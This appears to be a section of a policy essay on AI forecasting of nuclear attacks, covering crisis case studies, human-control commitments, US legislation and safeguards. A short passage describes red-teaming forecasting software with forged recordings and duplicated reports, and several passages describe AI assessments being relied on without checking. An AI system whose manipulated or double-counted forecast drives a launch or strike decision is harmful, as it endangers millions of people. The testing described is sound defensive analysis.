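The strategic warning was accurate, but Washington neither pre-empted the attack nor prevented it. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and bombing the Russian army as it assembled would have risked a nuclear war. The threat of sanctions did not deter Putin. The disclosures probably made a Russian pretext harder to believe and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of the invasion. They also created problems for Ukraine, whose president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

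In a nuclear case, the government that received the forecast might also be the target. Washington could watch the Russian build-up without fearing the loss of its own missiles, so waiting was much less dangerous for it. Russia also had no reason to think that Ukraine would destroy the Russian army first. A nuclear adversary whose plans appeared on television might fear that its forces would be destroyed first, and attack sooner.

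Evidence of a coming nuclear attack would probably also be harder to publish than photographs of Russian tanks, which anyone could look at. An intercepted order might be far more informative, but releasing it could lose the source. A picture of an empty pier would persuade few people. If a public warning led millions to leave their cities, the adversary might see the evacuation as preparation for war.

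A closer comparison is the autumn of 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had privately warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences". *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a commentator's newsletter, describes the odds as "a coin flip", but it is not a strong source. It also says that Petrov saw hundreds of missiles in 1983, when the warning system reported five. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but it is unclear whether the warning deterred it or the danger was smaller than it seemed. Once again, the United States was not the expected target.

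### Watching Pakistani bases

A recent confrontation between India and Pakistan is weak evidence that AI warning can calm a nuclear crisis. Analytic tools reportedly clarified activity at Pakistani bases during the confrontation, but the published claim is a single sentence that doesn't mention AI or identify the tools, the officials who used them or any decision they changed.

Other accounts of the fighting in May 2025 give it little support. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* describes less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan, so there may have been less to clarify. The Indian use of AI that the online magazine South Asian Voices discusses was for targeting. The magazine warned that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look alike on sensors, and that a mistaken strike on one could seem like an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces. The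 Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak n-clash* (2026) reports a SIPRI paper's warning that AI-generated disinformation hit the crisis, which could have "easily spiralled".

Software can monitor Pakistani bases. IANS's *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026) describes how the company MizarVision used automated object detection on a satellite image of the Nur Khan air base. The company identified a reinforced hangar under construction near the spot where an Indian missile had landed, and judged that Pakistan was building it to reduce its vulnerability. A forecasting system should account for defensive explanations like this one. But the image dates from April 2026, long after the fighting, and a hangar takes months to build, while a missile crew may need only hours to move.

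Working out whether a base has a nuclear role is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* explains that all of Pakistan's launchers are thought to be able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so even at a nuclear base most of them may have conventional missions. An AI system could count every launcher correctly and still fail to identify the ones with nuclear missions.

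Warning software might also detect activity without having the information to explain it. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian drone searching for radars near Sargodha may have accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). If Pakistani crews had rushed to protect the site, Indian software could have detected the movement but would have had no information that India had caused it. The claim that AI tools can clarify a crisis is plausible, since better images can rule out some fears, but so far it is weak evidence that AI has calmed a nuclear crisis.

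### Does AI give leaders more time or less?

The same crisis can bring both the extra time Messmer hopes for and the haste SIPRI fears. Suppose the first signs of an attack appear 48 hours ahead. If analysts need 36 hours to piece them together, the president has 12 hours left. If software does it in one hour, the president has 47. But if Red's software lets Red notice and answer Blue's moves in two hours instead of a day, the president will have much less time for the second decision than for the first.

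Being able to disperse forces quickly can make it safer to wait. If officers can disperse the bombers in two hours instead of eight, the president can wait six hours longer before giving the order. But an adversary's faster targeting could press a country with mobile missiles to use them sooner. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Maven, the US military's image-analysis software, had cut one unit's targeting process in an exercise from hours to minutes, "from sensing to target engagement".

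The agency that runs Maven to find targets in satellite images also wants it to provide warning. According to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the agency next aims to spot "anomalies" as well as known objects. A system that both finds targets and provides warning could give an American president more time to think but leave an adversary with less.

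Leaders' expectations matter too. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who says some people want to know "everything about everything all the time", which is more than the agency can deliver. A president used to constant updates might find six hours without one unbearable, even if no decision is needed in that time.

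*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) weighs the two effects and judges that AI's influence on escalation is, on balance, "somewhat likely" to make war between great powers more probable. It also says that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the lost capacity to de-escalate, if governments deploy them in time. Both conclusions are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper leaves several counterarguments unresolved.

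An article in South Asian Voices argued that AI-enabled systems almost entirely bypass the old sequence of verifying an event, deliberating and then responding, though it conceded that governments rarely followed that sequence. India's recent crises offer a rough check on this claim. In 2019 India bombed Pakistan 12 days after the attack on its soldiers at Pulwama. In 2025, when its forces were using AI for targeting, it waited 15 days after the attack on tourists at Pahalgam. So AI did not visibly speed up the political decision to strike. Once the fighting began, both sides had to respond within hours, and faster software would be most likely to rush those decisions.

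## Rules and safeguards for AI attack forecasts

Governments have made promises about the order to launch nuclear weapons, but hardly any about the forecasts that might lead to it. Other proposals would change the forecasts, how leaders interpret them, what a first strike would gain, or how much the adversary has to fear.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step, but Shanahan notes that it is not binding.

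The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise earlier, in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. They promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording should cover forecasts, but the paper does not mention AI, and a government could claim to have kept the promise if an analyst merely forwarded the forecast. Shanahan adds that the US State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI for other countries to join. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

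Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not party to either statement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches by itself, but have not formally renounced one. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition of human control or held sustained talks on how each would put it into practice. The association wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

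Some states may not want to be bound by such rules. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, or hope to kill the leader first, and an automatic response would remove both the doubt and the hope. The Soviet Union built a retaliatory system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders. But even a government that wanted automatic retaliation would have little reason to want a machine that launched because of a forecast, since that machine would start the war itself.

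### American law

The U.S. Congress has also focused on the launch. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no rule for the advice the president gets before deciding, and it supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks.

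In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the 2027 act, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not do so. The House passed its own version of the act by 216 votes to 212, E&E News's *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* reported. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, so the prohibition was not yet law.

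Two less prominent provisions are more relevant to forecasting. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the 2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track how effective and safe its AI is. The Senate draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered warning software, developers would get badly needed records of false alarms in real crises.

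### Deciding on the basis of a machine's forecast

Suppose two presidents would each strike if the chance of an enemy attack exceeded 40 per cent. From the same evidence, one president's software puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other's puts it at 83 per cent. Only the second president strikes. Both governments kept their promise of human control, because each president made the decision personally.

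The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI had sped up events so much that leaders needed it to keep up. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

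Agahi gives a non-nuclear example of the danger. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on such assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Whatever part AI played in the Minab strike, requiring a human to approve each strike does not correct errors in the information that person is given.

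The West Point results suggest that training may help somewhat, but a president cannot check a forecast against an enemy's intentions the way those cadets could check an answer by looking at an aircraft's tail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For a forecast, this would mean rules about how developers test it and how officials present it.

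### Testing the forecast

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. Shanahan wants rigorous red teaming for AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence systems outside NC3. A team testing a forecasting system could feed it a forged recording, or the same report twice under different names. If the second copy raised the estimated chance of attack from 5 to 20 per cent, the developers would know that the software was counting the same evidence twice.

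Red-team tests can show how easily someone could cause a false alarm. They are much less informative about missed attacks, because the red team has to guess what preparations for a real attack would look like.

A draft bill posted by Senator Chris Coons (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that AI systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also require that operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off. This is useful for a drone, but switching off a forecasting system does little good if the president has already read its forecast.

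The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Initiative thinks AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers would now have to examine the intelligence software that shapes what leaders believe, as well as command systems.

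A government can hold such a review without negotiating with anyone or showing an adversary its secrets. Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. According to the Initiative, developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the technology. The software also changes more often than reviewers examine it. If a supplier updated a model every month and reviewers came every five years, they would examine one version in 60. A government could require a shorter test after each update, but an adversary could not tell whether it had done so.

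### Keeping forecasts apart from launch detection

An AI forecast could make officers too ready to believe a false launch alarm. One remedy is to require the crews who watch for missiles to judge each alarm from sensor data alone and report their judgment before anyone combines it with the forecast.

Suppose analysts put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, and a forecasting system then issues an alarm that is 95 times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. The alarm raises the chance to about 9 per cent. A satellite then detects a faint flash that is ten times as likely in an attack, which raises the chance to 49 per cent. But if the satellite crew has already heard about the forecast, it may overstate the evidence, in effect reporting the flash as 950 times as likely in an attack. The president would then count the forecast twice and put the chance at 99 per cent.

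This rule would reverse the older American practice, described by Bruce Blair, of counting strategic intelligence as one of three indications of an attack. The president should still see the forecast, because if a good system has found no preparations for an attack, that is a strong reason to doubt a launch alarm.

The Arms Control Association also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems. These would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could prevent a forecast from changing the alert level until a named officer had confirmed it. Ordinary procedures may need firebreaks too, as the needless take-off of a flying command post in June 1980 showed.

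### Showing what the number depends on

Suppose a forecast puts the chance of attack at 45 per cent, averaged over two cases. The chance is 80 per cent if an intercepted order is genuine and 10 per cent if it is a forgery, and analysts think each is equally likely. A president with a strike threshold of 40 per cent would strike if they saw only the average, but would probably ask someone to check the order first if they knew about it.

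In Ellsberg's model, striking at once means a loss of 40. If the president first checks the order and it is genuine, the president strikes and still loses 40. If it is a forgery, the president waits, and the average loss is only 10. If the two are equally likely, the average loss with checking is 25, plus any loss from what the enemy might do during the delay. From a range of "10 to 80 per cent", the president would learn that the estimate was shaky, but would know to check the order only if the forecast named it.

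The briefing should also disclose which parts a machine wrote. Shanahan thinks US leaders should at least require this whenever generative AI contributes to assessments used to develop nuclear options. In its September 2026 request for threat-analysis software, the Pentagon already asked suppliers to show the system's reasoning and sources. But in a three-minute briefing, too much detail can be as bad as too little. An adviser who favours a strike could also quote only the top of the range.

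### The advisory board's method applied to one alert

In its study of the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board weighed each explanation for Soviet behavior by its probability and by the risk of wrongly rejecting it, a method it called "comparative risk assessment." The board listed three explanations that analysts could have considered in 1984. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to stop new American missiles, they might have been exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle and a poor economy, or they might really have feared a first strike. The board thought an analyst at the time could reasonably have rated either of the first two as most probable, although it believed this would have been a mistake. But wrongly rejecting the third was far more dangerous, which should have been clear even to an analyst who considered it unlikely.

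Suppose Red's mobile missiles leave their garages during a crisis, and Blue's system raises an alert. Blue's analysts estimate a 10 per cent chance that Red is about to attack, a 50 per cent chance that it fears an attack, and a 40 per cent chance that it is holding an exercise. The table gives invented losses to Blue for four responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Blue would lose 60 by striking first, whatever Red intends, because Red's missiles have already left their garages and many would survive.

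| Blue's response | If Red is about to attack (10%) | If Red is afraid (50%) | If it is an exercise (40%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Call Red and take quiet precautions | 85 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Order a general alert | 70 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Strike first | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The quiet precautions come out best. But the example also shows a gap in the board's method, because the risk of wrongly rejecting an explanation depends on what the government would do afterwards. If Blue fails to realise that Red is afraid, it loses 14 points more than necessary by ordering an alert, and 59 more by striking. Analysts therefore need to list possible responses as well as explanations.

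A first strike looks worse when the president considers more responses. If the only choices were striking and doing nothing, striking would be better once the chance of attack rose above about 60 per cent (keeping the other two explanations in the same proportion to each other). If the president considers all four responses, the general alert becomes the best choice above about 38 per cent, and striking becomes the best only above about 83 per cent.

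Officials could choose numbers to suit the decision they already wanted, but they would have to write the numbers down, and colleagues could test them. In this example, even if the loss from a general alert when Red was afraid were only 2 points, the quiet precautions would still be slightly better.

The board thought that analysts who search for one strong conclusion tend to assume that tomorrow will be like today and that the adversary thinks as they do. It did not want rival teams of analysts to debate each other, and it doubted that any simple reorganisation would fix the problem. It expected improvement only if policymakers insisted on seeing the alternatives. They would have to do so well before a crisis, because nobody will want to devise a table of losses with only 48 hours left.

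### Making a first strike less attractive

Better briefings do not change the incentive to strike first. The Arms Control Association urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

If the United States gave up launch on warning, a false launch alarm could no longer lead it to fire, and the president would not have to decide within minutes. Russia and China would have less reason to fear an American mistake. But a president could still strike because of a forecast, before any launch. A declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter or respond to nuclear attack might not prevent such a strike, since a government could argue that destroying missiles about to be launched serves that purpose. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first, like China's, would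 rule it out more clearly, though a frightened leader could break that promise.

The usual objection is that restraint invites attack. Suppose an attacker could destroy nine-tenths of 400 American missiles in their silos. The United States might fire back all 400 if it launched on warning, but only about 40 if it waited. Its submarines at sea would still carry hundreds of warheads in either case, so the attacker would gain very little from American restraint. In Ellsberg's terms, with peace worth 0 and suffering a first strike worth −100, the value of attacking might rise from −98 to −96, which would lower the attacker's threshold from 98 to 96 per cent. The objection is a good one for a country with almost all its weapons in silos or garages. If waiting raised the value of attacking it from −90 to −50, its enemy's threshold would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Such a country would need more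 survivable weapons before it could safely wait.

Retiring the most vulnerable missiles would also reduce the pressure, but every year since 2017 Congress has prohibited the US Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the 2026 act makes this minimum permanent and requires the Air Force to keep all 450 of its launch facilities. Together these rules preserve the missiles that create the pressure to launch, though neither stops a president from giving up launch on warning.

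A government can make its forces more survivable without a treaty, by keeping more submarines at sea or practising dispersal. This is useful because, according to Perry World House, nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. Some of that investment could increase the danger, including Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. A defence that could stop 50 missiles would stop a tenth of a 500-missile attack, but half of the retaliation by an enemy with 100 missiles left after a first strike. Russia and China might therefore see Golden Dome as an aid to an American first strike, even if the United States built it only for protection.

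### Notices and hotlines

Governments can also tell each other about missile tests and military exercises in advance, so that analysts are less likely to mistake them for signs of an attack. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and a year later they agreed to announce one major strategic bomber exercise a year. Neither agreement depended on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026. China, which tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, is not a party to either notification agreement.

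A notice is useful only if it reaches the people or machines that make the forecast. In 1995, Norway's notice apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. Forecasting software could read such notices directly and treat an announced exercise as one likely explanation of unusual movements. It should not treat the exercise as harmless, since an attacker could use it as cover.

The advisory board recommended that the United States review how it manages its exercises and intelligence collection, which can look like preparations for war. Before an exercise, officials could run the plan through AI software that imitates an adversary's warning system, then drop the steps that caused the most alarm and added the least to the training.

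A hotline lets leaders ask about unannounced military movements. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. The Institute for Security and Technology, for which Murphy wrote *Two Black Boxes*, is developing CATALINK, a communications system intended to keep working in a crisis and help prevent escalation. A secure link could also help a leader disown a forged recording. But these links help only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

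### Sharing warning data

Schelling's idea that a country might gain by improving its enemy's warning system came close to a practical test. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange data on missile launches. The centre never opened. The two governments disagreed about taxes and liability for damages, and relations later became too bad for the project to recover.

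Such a centre might have shortened an alarm like the one in 1995, because American officers could have told the Russians at once that no American submarine had fired. It would have been less useful against a mistaken forecast. The officers were to share records of launches, which both sides could compare with their own sensors, but nobody has an equivalent record of intentions.

Two governments could still share some information about their forecasts. If Blue told Red that its estimate of the chance of attack had jumped to 30 per cent because four submarines had left port, Red could explain that they had left because of a storm. Sharing would also reduce the fear that each side feels when it doesn't know what the other's system has reported. But Blue would reveal what it watches, and a Red leader planning an attack could keep the submarines in port next time.

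It would be safer for governments to tell each other only about warning signs that an attacker could not easily avoid, such as moving warheads out of storage. Each side could say in peacetime that it would find such a move especially alarming. A government that was not planning an attack would then know what to avoid in a crisis, and an attacker would learn little, since it would have to move the warheads anyway.

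### Secrecy and verification

Inspectors can count missiles and look inside a bomber, but they would have more trouble verifying a government's promise to keep forecasts out of its launch-detection system. The government could show them one version of the software and run another, or connect the forecasting and detection systems an hour after they left. It would also be reluctant to let them look, because the software would reveal the government's sources and blind spots.

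Perry World House lists further obstacles to an agreement: AI changes quickly, governments want to stay flexible while they learn what a technology can do, and private companies do much of the development. It considers these problems real but often overstated. In its view, armed forces absorb new technology so slowly that an agreement made now would remain relevant for years, and negotiators could refer to the partly public standards and tests for commercial AI without exposing classified programmes.

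The second reply is stronger. Two governments could agree on a public set of tests, such as one that checks whether a system counts a duplicated report twice, and each could run them in private. Neither could prove that it had passed, but both would have a reason to run the tests honestly, since a system that counts evidence twice endangers its owner too. The first reply fits command systems better than intelligence software, because an agency can replace intelligence software with an update.

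Any agreement would also have to suit three large nuclear powers instead of two. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document, even after the chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. A government can adopt fail-safe reviews and comparative risk assessment without an agreement, because they make it less likely to start a war by mistake even if its adversary does nothing.
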